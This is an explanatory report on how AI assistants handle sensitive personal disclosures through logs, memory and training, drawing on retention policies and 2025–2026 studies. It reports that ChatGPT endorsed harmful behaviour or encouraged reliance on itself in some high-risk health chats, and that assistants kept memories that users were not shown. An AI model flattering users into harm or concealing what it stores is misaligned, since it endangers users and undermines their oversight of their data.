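# Sensitive personal disclosures to AI assistants: memory, training data or neither

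## What happens to a private disclosure after it is typed?

People give AI companies a good deal of private information when they use assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to draft letters, look up symptoms or think through family and money matters. A sensitive disclosure is anything a user tells an assistant about private matters such as health, sexuality, religion, politics or finances, whether their own or someone else's. The company can save it in the assistant's memory, which is stored text about a user that the assistant adds to that user's later conversations. It can use the conversation as training data, which is text engineers use to adjust a model. It can also do both, or neither.

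A hypothetical user writes, "I have been on sertraline since my miscarriage in March. Help me write to my manager asking for Fridays off." She has told the assistant that she lost a pregnancy, when it happened, and that she takes an antidepressant, probably for depression or anxiety. The letter may mention none of this.

### Where the message goes

The message travels to the company's servers and enters the model's context window, the text a model can read while producing a reply. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the window as a working memory of limited size. It holds the conversation so far, plus any instructions and retrieved documents that the product adds. The product supplies the earlier messages again at every turn, so the assistant can still refer to, or quote, a user's mention of a miscarriage ten replies earlier. The text drops out once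 the conversation ends or outgrows the window. Ordinary use doesn't change the model itself, so the user has nothing to delete from it.

The company also saves the conversation on its own systems as a chat log, which lets the user scroll back to her letter a month later. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a log stays in the account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then removes it from view at once and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. It makes exceptions for chats that it has already de-identified (stripped of names and other identifiers) and separated from the account, and for chats that it must keep for security or legal reasons. For example, a court order in The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI affected how long the company kept deleted chats, and OpenAI published an explanation for its users.

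In *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also promises deletion within 30 days, but it may keep a chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag a breach of the usage rules. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* sets a default retention period of 18 months, which users can cut to three months or extend indefinitely. Even temporary chats, which are kept out of history, memory and training, remain stored for up to 30 days at OpenAI and 72 hours at Google.

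Some of the conversation may leave the company. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and Vekaria (2026) typed a sensitive prompt into 20 popular chatbots and recorded the network traffic. Seventeen shared information with at least one third party. Fifteen sent conversation addresses or chat identifiers to advertising, analytics or social media services, and three sent readable snippets of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay what visitors did. This traffic comes from tracking code in the chatbot's web page, so a company's choice about memory or training does not determine whether data is shared this way.

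If the assistant has a memory feature, it may save a much shorter note about the message, such as "User takes sertraline; had a miscarriage in March." The company stores this note with the user's account, outside the model, until the user deletes it or the system rewrites it. Users who know the note exists can read and delete it in the settings. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 memory entries in ChatGPT histories that users had donated for research. They searched the message before each entry for a request such as "remember this" and found one in under 5% of cases. The entries come from the version of ChatGPT's memory in use up to February 2026, which OpenAI has since rebuilt.

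Employees and contractors may also read the message. OpenAI says its authorised staff and service providers may do so to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve models. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to outside reviewers. This helps hide her identity from the reviewer, but it also means that deleting her activity doesn't delete the reviewed copy, which Google keeps for up to three years. Disconnecting the chat protects her less if the text itself contains names. The sertraline message contains none, but the finished letter may include hers and her manager's.

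A disclosure can also be copied into a training set, a collection that engineers assemble to build models, and the user cannot check whether her conversation is in it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company can train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and opting out covers only new conversations. Even after she opts out, rating a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down can send the entire conversation to training. If a user allows training, Anthropic keeps her chats in de-identified form for up to five years, but it leaves a chat out of future training if she deletes it.

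Removing names would not change a word of the sertraline message, so de-identification protects it less than the term suggests. Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested a stricter method in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They removed all messages in which 1,057 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had stated their own demographics, then asked a language model to infer those demographics from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The model relied on stereotypes and misidentified half of the women as men. Redacted chats can therefore still reveal a person's demographics, or lead a model to infer false ones.

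### How training on conversations changes a model

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In pre-training, engineers run the model over an enormous body of text and have it predict each token from those before it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early predictions are close to random. After each round, the training program compares the predictions with the tokens that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more likely.

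The arithmetic shows how small one person's part is. The error on a token, its loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A correct token with probability 0.01 produces a loss of about 4.6; at probability 0.011 the loss falls to about 4.5. In its simplest form, the program averages the loss over a batch of *B* texts and updates the weights θ:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_\theta \, \ell_i(\theta)$$

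Here ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the loss on text *i*, and its gradient ∇ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the direction in which changing the weights increases that loss fastest. The program moves the weights a small amount η in the opposite direction. A single text contributes 1/*B* of one step, and training takes a great many steps.

Pre-training produces a model that continues text. Fine-tuning turns it into an assistant. Engineers adjust the weights further, using a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as requests paired with good replies, or a reward signal derived from people's ratings of replies. Lin stresses that fine-tuning changes the same weights that carry the model's general knowledge, so nobody can later remove it like a filter. Companies can use user conversations at this stage. If a company fine-tuned a model on the sertraline conversation, the model would become slightly more likely to answer a request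 like hers with a tactful letter. The calculation that adjusts the weights would also include any details the reply repeated, such as the name of the medicine.

Engineers then freeze the weights, and every user of that model gets the same ones. Chatting does not update them, so the message could affect only a later version. The company keeps the weights for as long as it runs the model or builds on it. No one can open them and find the sertraline sentence stored in a particular place. OpenAI writes that its models do not store copies of their training data, which describes the format correctly but omits that models sometimes reproduce passages of training text, especially famous or boilerplate ones, as Lin points out. Deleting the chat does not undo the training. Anthropic tells users that their data stays in models it has already trained and in training runs already under way.

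An assistant's memory stores a disclosure as a readable sentence in the user's account. The sentence can reappear to the user, or to anyone else who opens the account, and the user can correct or delete it. Training makes small changes to model weights that everyone shares. The user cannot find or edit those changes, and if the model ever reproduced the words, a stranger might see them.

### Four possible policies

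Since the two uses are separate, a company can combine them in four ways, with these results for the invented user.

| Policy | Her later chats | Future models |
|---|---|---|
| Both memory and training | The assistant can take the miscarriage and the medicine into account without being told again | Her conversation has a small influence on replies to everyone |
| Memory only | The same | No influence from her conversation |
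| Training only | She has to explain herself again each time | Her conversation has a small influence on replies to everyone |
| Neither | She has to explain herself again each time | No influence from her conversation |

Users can already arrive at each combination of memory and training through their settings, sometimes without meaning to. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, someone with a personal ChatGPT account can keep her history and still turn training off. If she leaves memory on, the assistant can remember her disclosures, but they aren't used for training. Someone who turns off only memory because she finds the assistant's recall unsettling still leaves her chats available for training, which is on by default for personal plans. A temporary chat comes closest to neither, though the company still keeps a log for safety checks.

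A policy can treat parts of a conversation differently. An assistant could remember that this user wants Fridays off but not the reason, or a company could train on the letter with its opening sentence removed. This requires software that can identify which parts are sensitive.

### How much people disclose

Estimates of how often people disclose private matters range from 8% of conversations to over 70%, largely because researchers have counted different things in different samples. The high figure comes from an early study of real chats by Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024). *Trust No Bot* used a sample of 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of one million chats from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. A commercial detector found personally identifiable information, such as names or email addresses, in over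 70% of the queries, although WildChat's creators had already tried to remove it. GPT-4 classified almost 15% of the same sample as touching on sensitive topics that these detectors do not look for, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

The 70% figure overstates how much people reveal about themselves, because the detector counted the names of fictional characters and mistook some computer code for web addresses and organisations. Mireshghallah and colleagues acknowledge that free access may also have skewed the sample by attracting people with sensitive or forbidden requests. Their more durable finding is that looking for identifiers misses some sensitive content. Healthcare came up in 4.1% of the conversations, and people can discuss their health without typing a name.

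A much larger study, *Chatbot Confessions* by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, appeared in the 2026 *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*. In August 2025 they gathered public links that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot had created to their conversations, and that search engines or web archives had then picked up. They analysed only the users' side of 100,342 conversations, 87,035 of them from ChatGPT. Pattern-matching software replaced items such as email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders. A language model on the researchers' own hardware then searched for 44 types of private data and rated the risk of each find.

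The search found 9,623 disclosures in 8,131 conversations, or 8% of all conversations searched. Locations were the largest group, followed by profile details such as names, jobs and family. There were 447 financial disclosures and 327 about health. The model rated 23% of the disclosures as high or critical risk, a category that includes passwords, account details and health records of identifiable people.

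Mollaeefar and colleagues call their 8% a lower bound, because people publish chats that they think are fit for others to see. That reasoning is sound for a subject like miscarriage, which few people would share through a public link. The study also left out religion, race, political opinion and sexual orientation, which its designers thought were too hard to judge reliably. However, its detector errs in both directions. When three privacy experts checked 200 of the conversations, the detector had caught 69 of the 100 that contained a disclosure and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 100. It reported locations about twice as often as the experts did, often because a conversation mentioned a city.

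The study's most striking result is that most disclosures in long conversations came in the last quarter. Of the 2,036 conversations long enough for the researchers to process in several pieces (roughly 15,000 characters or more), 407 (20%) contained a disclosure, about two and a half times the overall rate. Mollaeefar and colleagues divided each of the 407 into quarters by the number of user messages and found 1,182 separate disclosures. The first three quarters contained 149, 143 and 181 of them, and the last contained 709, or 60%.

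They suggest that users may lose sight of privacy as a conversation deepens, much as people confide more in someone they have come to trust. They also concede that the task could explain the pattern, since someone drafting a letter may settle the wording first and add names, dates and reasons at the end. Their data cannot separate the two explanations. The result rests on 407 conversations, or 0.4% of the sample, and chats with many disclosures count for more. Under either explanation, a privacy choice that appears only when a chat opens comes too early, because users do not yet know what they will say.

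Complete chat histories avoid the bias of public links. Zaman and Hoque used a language model to sort the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, 179,057 conversations in all. About 21% contained personal health information. The largest part of this broad category was age, gender or occupation, which users gave as background to a question about health or fitness. The sertraline message belongs with a smaller group that covers mental health, reproductive health, sexually transmitted infections and drug use. That group made up 8% of the health disclosures, or 1.7% of all conversations. Zaman and Garimella used data from the same donation project but counted single messages and a wider range of personal facts, which they found in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. Donated histories have a different bias, because people with the most to hide are probably the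 least willing to donate them.

Disclosure also depends on the subject. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), another analysis of real ChatGPT conversations, found personal data in 51% of conversations about health and more than half of those about mental health. In a survey reported in DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a third of chatbot users said they tell the software things they keep from other people, though DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and benefits when people worry about privacy.

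The numbers are largest for health. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found that about as many American adults turn to AI for health information as to social media, many of them because of the cost of care or trouble getting it. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a Pew Research Center survey, lists self-diagnosis and understanding lab results among the reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) gave a worldwide figure of more than 300 million people a week with health-related questions. Not every question is a disclosure, since anyone can ask what sertraline does, but if one in ten of those people added something about their own health, that would be more than 30 million people a week.

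When OpenAI gave a limited group of users a separate health section, more than 70% of their health conversations took place outside it. The company now lets users connect medical records to ordinary chats, and it does not train on those records or on conversations that use them, whatever the user's settings. Other conversations follow the ordinary training setting, including one in which a woman types the sertraline message into a normal chat with no records connected.

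## What is gained by remembering sensitive disclosures, or by training on them?

Suppose the woman who takes sertraline returns two months later and asks for something herbal to lift her mood. St John's wort is a common suggestion, but it can interact dangerously with sertraline. If the assistant saved a note about her medicine, the product can put the note in the context window and the assistant can warn her. Otherwise she has to mention the sertraline again, and she may not know that it matters. Memory can save users from repeating themselves and supply facts they would not have thought to mention. The evidence that it saves effort is mostly testimony. Researchers have measured its effect on safety more often, though mostly on written test cases.

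### Less retelling

Memory can save people with lasting conditions from explaining them over and over. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. Seven welcomed memory because it spared them this repetition. A blind participant complained of a smart speaker, "She just cannot remember I'm blind." Taheri and colleagues count memory as an accessibility feature for participants who type slowly because of their disability. If designers weaken memory to protect privacy, these users have to do more work.

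Two of the 12 choose to accept that effort. One uses ChatGPT without an account so that it cannot build a profile of them, and the other repeats their instructions in every new session. OpenAI also gives less repetition as a reason to connect medical records to ChatGPT, but does not say how much time this saves users.

### Safer advice

An assistant can give advice that is sound for most people but dangerous for the person asking. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full chat histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. A language model rated the safety of ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted 3 or below as high risk. For 5,657 conversations, the users had revealed lasting facts about their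 health in earlier chats. The model rated these conversations twice, once without those facts and once with them.

About one in four conversations that looked low risk without the facts became high risk with them, and the share was almost the same in all four countries. Only 6% to 10% of the high-risk conversations became low risk. Fitness advice changed most. Depending on the country, 28% to 38% of these conversations were high risk without the facts, and 55% to 68% were high risk with them. Fasting or heavy lifting is fine for most adults, but not for someone with an ulcer, recent surgery or an eating disorder.

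The ratings come from a language model and describe risk, not injuries. People who had revealed health problems received riskier answers to begin with, so the one-in-four figure does not apply to all health chats. However, one researcher read 128 conversations that the model had rated high risk and found a specific fault in each.

These results show how much an assistant could gain from using what its users have already disclosed, but not that memory produces that gain. In the high-risk cases that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the necessary fact was usually in the user's history. ChatGPT used such facts to adjust its tone and content, but did not add warnings or send the user to a doctor. Five of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed had seen an assistant ignore a physical limit they had told it about. One, who has muscular dystrophy and uses a power wheelchair, told the assistant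 they felt unwell, and it suggested a walk.

Experiments that give a model the user's background have had mixed results. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. A language model rated the answers at about 5 out of 7 for an unspecified user, but at 3 for highly vulnerable people described in profiles written by professionals. The researchers then added up to five facts about the person to each question, choosing either the facts that professionals considered most relevant or those that users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither set of facts closed the gap. This counts against the simplest kind of memory, which also adds a few facts to the prompt.

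*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) reports more encouraging results. All eight models it covers, which take both images and text, scored higher on each of five safety measures when they had the user's background. Even the strongest model rarely scored a 5 on any measure.

The clearest gain comes from guardrails, models that check whether an exchange is safe, when they are trained to use a patient's profile. *MedGuardBench* (2026) tests guardrails on 5,001 scenarios involving 87 common medicines, and compares some trained with profiles to others trained the same way without them. Those with profiles were 12 to 20 percentage points more accurate and raised far fewer false alarms. False alarms matter because people stop reading warnings that rarely apply to them, and a checker that knows nothing about the patient has to warn either everyone about St John's wort or no one. A remembered medicine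 therefore seems to help most when a separate step checks the advice against it.

Such a check depends on a complete memory. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory systems for health assistants, treats severe allergies and dangerous drug combinations as facts that a system must never lose. Many assistants store summaries, which can omit details. A user who believes the assistant knows about her penicillin allergy may stop mentioning it, so a memory that usually keeps the allergy could be more dangerous than no memory.

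*A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (2026) directly compares a health assistant with and without long-term memory. Its benchmark uses the records of 20 real hospital patients. The scores of the assistant with memory differed significantly from those of the version without it and of three other memory systems. Only 1.8% of the 4,680 test goals were questions about medicines, so the result is weak evidence about drug safety.

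OpenAI has offered an anecdote about memory helping a real person. In July 2025 its personalization lead, Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, described asking ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. According to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you*, a nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT suggested five, adding one because of lab results she had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. The story is plausible, but Wadsworth Kaplan leads work on the feature, and we can't tell from one success how often remembered results lead to bad suggestions.

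### Continuity

Someone with long-lasting depression might value an assistant that remembers how last month went. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested a milder version of this idea. They randomly assigned 992 people to one of three chatbots, which gave them relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One chatbot kept nothing between sessions, one received summaries of earlier sessions, and one received a profile based on a questionnaire.

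People who used the chatbot with memory found it clearly more personal than the one without, but no more useful or competent, and they felt no closer to it. Ratings of usefulness, competence and closeness rose over the five days in every group, which suggests that familiarity caused the increase. Memory may also have led people to reveal more. The number of personal disclosures in their messages grew faster with the memory chatbot, although the difference in the overall average (3.34 against 3.04) narrowly missed statistical significance. If the effect is real, memory encourages people to supply more of the information it stores.

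*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial, with 60 adults over four weeks. Both chatbots remembered past conversations, and one also received sleep, heart and activity data from a smart ring. Stress fell by 14.2% among people using the ring-based chatbot and by 3.6% among the others, a difference that chance could explain. People with the ring also praised the personalization three times as often. But the researchers did not assign people at random, and the recruitment flyer for the ring group advertised the ring, so some of that praise may have been for the ring itself.

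Neither trial settles the question for someone with long-term depression. Five days is short, and Shimgekar and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental health diagnosis. A person may also welcome an accurate memory at one time and find it painful at another. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who set up their own support chatbots, one participant wanted to block certain past conversations for a while and bring them back later, because readiness to revisit them changes.

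### What users want remembered

Two interview studies examined how people decide what an assistant should keep. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, August 2025) describes online interviews, focused on ChatGPT's memory, with 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27, many of them students. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up stored text and adding it to the prompt.) The researchers asked participants how they thought the memory worked, what they gained from it, what worried them and what they would let it store.

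Many participants misunderstood the feature. Some believed memory lasted only as long as one conversation, and others thought their chats were added to the training data. Zhang and colleagues point out that people who expect a chat to be forgotten may reveal more than they otherwise would. Users who confuse memory with training may also turn off a helpful memory feature and leave training on.

Participants were happy for ChatGPT to remember material that helped with their work, such as writing conventions, coding formats and key points from textbooks. They didn't want it to keep identity and bank card numbers, contact details, home addresses, unpublished research or political views. A few wanted something more intimate, and one said that a confidant should remember "what was confided". The researchers report that this sense of companionship often outweighed privacy concerns. Several participants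 asked for more control, such as approval before the system saves a memory, automatic deletion after a set time, or separate identities for different tasks. One doubted that deleting a memory would remove it from the company's database.

Health hardly appears in those answers, but it is central to a study by Taheri and colleagues, published in September 2026. They interviewed 12 people aged 25 to 74, recruited through disability organisations and online groups, for about an hour each. The participants included people who are blind, are deaf, use wheelchairs or have chronic illnesses, and two who had cut back on AI assistants. The lead researcher is disabled and told participants so. She believes this made them franker but acknowledges the risk that she led them.

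When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six of the 12 first described an instruction they had given it, such as to avoid stray punctuation because they use a screen reader, or to suggest places that a wheelchair can enter. They tended to name a diagnosis only for medical questions, or when they expected the assistant to work out its consequences. A memory can therefore be useful without holding the most sensitive fact. "Wants Fridays off" is enough to help the woman in the example with her next letter to her manager, but an assistant needs the name of the medicine to warn about St John's wort.

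The participants disagreed about what the assistant should forget. One did not mind it knowing about skin problems but might not want it to remember questions about "feminine health". Another wanted nothing medical saved. A third preferred that it remember everything, as long as nobody else could open the account. Several had also seen disability details come up in unrelated conversations.

In one study, the interviewer suggested a switch on each message to control whether the assistant remembers it. Four of the eight people who discussed this rejected it. One said they couldn't define beforehand when a fact would be relevant. All five who discussed a visible record of what the assistant stores, and of which stored facts it uses in an answer, liked the idea. Zhang's participants were keener on approving memories one by one, but some had never used the feature, and people may like constant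 approval less in practice than they expect. The two studies had 12 and 18 participants, so they show a range of opinions but not how common each one is.

### What conversations add to training

Remembering a disclosure helps the person who made it. Training on it might help everyone who uses a later model, so it helps that person only if they use one.

Unlike most web text, which is finished writing, a chat log contains a request as someone typed it, the reply, and what the person did next. For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University used a language model to sort the user messages in the WildChat collection. In 26.5% of the messages, the user tried again and gave some indication of what was wrong. Another 4.8% repeated a request without adding anything, and only 1.25% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of user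 messages were corrections or clarifications of this kind. Ratings are a more direct signal, but a written complaint often explains what was wrong, which a thumbs down does not.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from complaints without asking anyone to label them. They take a conversation, the assistant's reply and the user's next message. A model then calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the reply, first without seeing the user's next message and then with it:

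$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of the reply's *i*-th token before the model sees the user's next message, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is its probability afterwards. Suppose the sertraline letter mentions the miscarriage, and the user replies, "Take that out, he doesn't know." The model might give the word "miscarriage" a probability of 0.20 before seeing her complaint and 0.05 after. Then *A* is log(0.05/0.20), or about −1.4. Training makes the word less likely in similar replies when *A* is negative and more likely when it is positive. In this case the model would learn to leave private reasons out of letters to managers, which is valuable.

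The same example shows why it is hard to separate the lesson from the disclosure, because her complaint only makes sense beside the sentence about the miscarriage. Mollaeefar and colleagues found that disclosures in long conversations cluster towards the end, and corrections dominate the later turns in WildChat. A company that discarded the late, revealing parts of conversations would therefore probably discard many of the corrections too.

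Training on these signals improves models modestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small open-weight models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to those of a reference model, a model with 8 billion weights rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A smaller version rose from 37.9% to 46.1% but got slightly worse at hard maths and coding questions. Jin and colleagues also beat their comparison methods with WildChat data, but had to filter out poor-quality examples first. They reported that average accuracy on reasoning rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, though simulated users supplied the feedback in that test.

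OpenAI tells users that their content makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer. When Anthropic began asking consumers for permission to train on their chats in 2025, it promised better coding, analysis and reasoning, and more accurate systems for detecting harmful content. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), those systems would also be less likely to flag harmless conversations. That is a good reason to include some sensitive chats, because a detector trained without examples of ordinary grief could mistake it for an emergency. Neither company quantified the gain in these statements.

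### Whether other data could replace sensitive chats

The argument for training on sensitive chats is that they show how people describe illness and distress. People mention a symptom halfway through a question about work, leave out the important part, or joke about something serious. If a company removes every such conversation, its engineers have to improve health answers using invented patients. Sensitive conversations are also where improvement is needed most. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella rated 40% to 48% of conversations about the user's medical conditions and care as high risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those seeking general health information.

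Some disabled users make a similar argument. One person interviewed by Taheri and colleagues had described themselves as an author "with" multiple sclerosis, and a writing assistant suggested changing this to "despite having". Another participant hoped that conversations with disabled people would counter the stereotypes in training data, and did not mind contributing data if nobody could link it to them.

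Synthetic conversations, in which a language model plays the user, are the cheapest substitute for real disclosures, but they represent distress poorly. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) compares them with real counselling conversations and finds that they have a similar structure and average emotional tone but lack the emotional swings of people in distress. *PSI-Bench* (2026) also finds that simulated patients with depression behave differently from real ones.

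Even ordinary customers are hard to simulate. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 29% of real people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those GPT-4o wrote while playing a customer. The simulated customers were also polite about three times as often. An assistant trained only on courteous, forthcoming patients could fail with someone who types "cant sleep again whats the point". Therapy transcripts do not solve this problem because, according to *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, people are usually much more direct with chatbots than with therapists.

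Clinicians can write more demanding cases. Hundreds of physicians work with OpenAI to write realistic scenarios and detailed marking schemes for the answers. OpenAI reports that its models have improved at recognising emergencies, asking for missing information and explaining uncertainty. Every GPT-5.6 model also scored higher than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of difficult health tasks. These results are the best evidence that a developer can improve health answers with purpose-written material, but they are incomplete evidence because OpenAI can also train on ordinary health chats unless the user opts out, and it has not reported how much each source contributed.

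Written test cases can also miss faults that real chats reveal. Across the donated histories, the share of high-risk answers rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. It then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2, the newest model in the data. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cannot tell whether the models or the changing questions caused the rise. If the models caused it, any gains on curated tests did not carry over to these users. The rise also gives some reason to doubt that more user conversations will solve the problem, since OpenAI was training on them by default.

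Methods that learn from follow-up messages might not solve this, because they learn what the user wanted. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method is equivalent to maximising the satisfaction of the user in the conversation. That works well for formatting and tone, but someone with an eating disorder may be delighted with a fasting plan and annoyed by a suggestion to see a doctor. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that ChatGPT endorsed harmful behaviour or encouraged reliance on itself in a quarter of the 128 high-risk conversations, mostly in chats about emotional wellbeing. Training on such chats without a clinician's judgment could make this worse.

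Conversations that people knowingly give or sell look like the strongest substitute, because they keep the real wording and leave the choice with the user. Kleine Buening and colleagues improved their small models with 14,000 conversations that people had agreed to share, about as many as the 15,555 health conversations from paid donors. Clinicians could grade the donated replies, so that training would not depend on whether the user was pleased. However, donors are unrepresentative. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donors were crowdworkers, mostly young men in India and Pakistan, and the most painful histories are probably missing. To find out how much that matters, a developer could train one model on donated, clinician-graded chats and another on ordinary sensitive chats, then compare their answers to real health questions. None of these studies did so.

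## What do memory systems store, and where does it resurface?

Memory helps the woman in the example only if the product saves the note about sertraline, retrieves it when it is relevant and leaves it out where it does not belong. Researchers have tested all three steps, mostly since late 2025, and found faults in each.

### How an assistant writes and uses a memory

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the process with two functions, *W* for writing and *R* for retrieving. The memory bank *M* is everything the product remembers about one user. The input *U* is her message together with anything she attaches. When she sends it, the bank becomes

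$$M' = M \cup W(U, M)$$

*W* takes the input and the existing memories and returns new ones, or nothing. In a later conversation she sends a new input *U′*, and the language model *G* produces the reply *y*:

$$y = G(U',\, R(U', M'))$$

*R* selects stored text, and the product puts that text in the context window along with the new message.

In the example, *W* writes the note about sertraline and the miscarriage, and *R* fetches it when she asks about herbal remedies. If *R* also fetches it when she asks for a letter to her landlord, the model receives it then too.

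Products carry out *W* in different ways. ChatGPT's model can save a memory itself by calling a tool, a separate program it can run during a conversation. In Mem0, a memory system that developers add to their own assistants, a second program reads the conversation and extracts facts to keep.

*R* can return everything. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *PersistBench*, from leaked system prompts (the instructions a company gives its model), that the main assistants usually add a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. In that design, the miscarriage is in the context window even when she asks for a pasta recipe. Alternatively, *R* can search the memories. The software converts each memory and the new message into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, compares them, and adds only the memories closest to the message.

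### Saved facts and rewritten summaries

The first equation describes a list of separate facts that grows over time. The user can find and delete the line about sertraline without changing the others. A product can instead keep one summary *S* and replace it after each conversation with a rewritten version, *S′* = *W*(*U*, *S*).

A summary stays short and can be updated with changes, such as a new medication dose. But it also mixes subjects. "Has wanted shorter weeks since losing a pregnancy in March" combines a work preference with a health fact, and nobody can remove or withhold the health fact without rewriting the sentence.

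In *Authorization Before Context*, Liu (2026) designs access rules for an assistant's memory. The system labels each stored fact with the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. A summary drawn from several conversations has no such labels for its parts, so the system cannot check it fact by fact and withholds the whole summary from everyone but the account's owner.

### What ChatGPT stored about its users

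The most detailed evidence about real memories concerns the list of saved facts that ChatGPT used until early 2026. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. The participants requested their ChatGPT data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it. ChatGPT's memory tool, "bio", left a trace in the data, so the researchers could match each memory to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memories in 1,058 conversations. Fifteen of the 80 participants had none.

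Only 84 of the entries (4%) followed a message with an explicit request, such as "remember" or "save". ChatGPT created the other 96% without one, though the search could miss requests phrased differently. Still, Zaman and Hoque's audit of a larger and very different group of users used a similar search and found almost the same figure.

The researchers had GPT-4o label each entry using the GDPR's definitions. It found personal data in 28% of entries, mostly names and details of people's economic, social or cultural identity. It found special category data, which the GDPR protects most strictly, in 7%, and 61% of those entries involved health. Even so, 54% of participants had at least one entry with special category data, and 35% had health facts stored. These shares appear to refer to the 65 people who had any memories, which would make 35% about 23 people. OpenAI stated in its documentation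 at the time that it trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information proactively unless a user asked.

The GDPR's categories don't cover some intimate material. GPT-4o also classified 52% of the entries as describing a mental state, most often a wish or goal. One recorded that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family. Such an entry might not count as health data, but many people would hesitate to show it to a colleague.

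Most memories were accurate. GPT-4o compared them with the user's history and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased there, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the low ratings came from facts in uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. Others came from guesses by ChatGPT. When one person asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. With a similar guess, it could record depression for someone who takes sertraline for anxiety.

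The 96% figure is the most reliable because it requires no judgment about what is sensitive. The 7% of entries with special category data and the 35% of people with health facts are less certain because both depend on GPT-4o's labels. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries by hand, and they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time on average. If GPT-4o mislabelled about a quarter of the entries, the true share with special category data could be far from 7%. The sample was also small, mostly male, and drawn mainly from the United States and Europe. Dash and colleagues later trained models to reword a question so that it reveals less about the person asking.

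### Memories that users cannot see

The memory page in an assistant's settings may not show everything the assistant can recall. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 personal facts each and worked those facts into ordinary requests for help, without asking the assistants to remember anything. They then deleted the chat history, left the memory in place, and asked about each fact. The details were unusual enough that a correct answer had to come from the account.

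ChatGPT had stored 67 of the 83 facts, including 91% of those about health. Copilot had stored 40%, Gemini 34% and Claude 31%, although Claude had stored every financial fact. ChatGPT's memory page listed only 33 facts, and Gemini and Copilot displayed none. Across the five assistants, asking about particular facts uncovered about 21 percentage points more than the memory pages did. Asking "What do you remember about me?" helped little.

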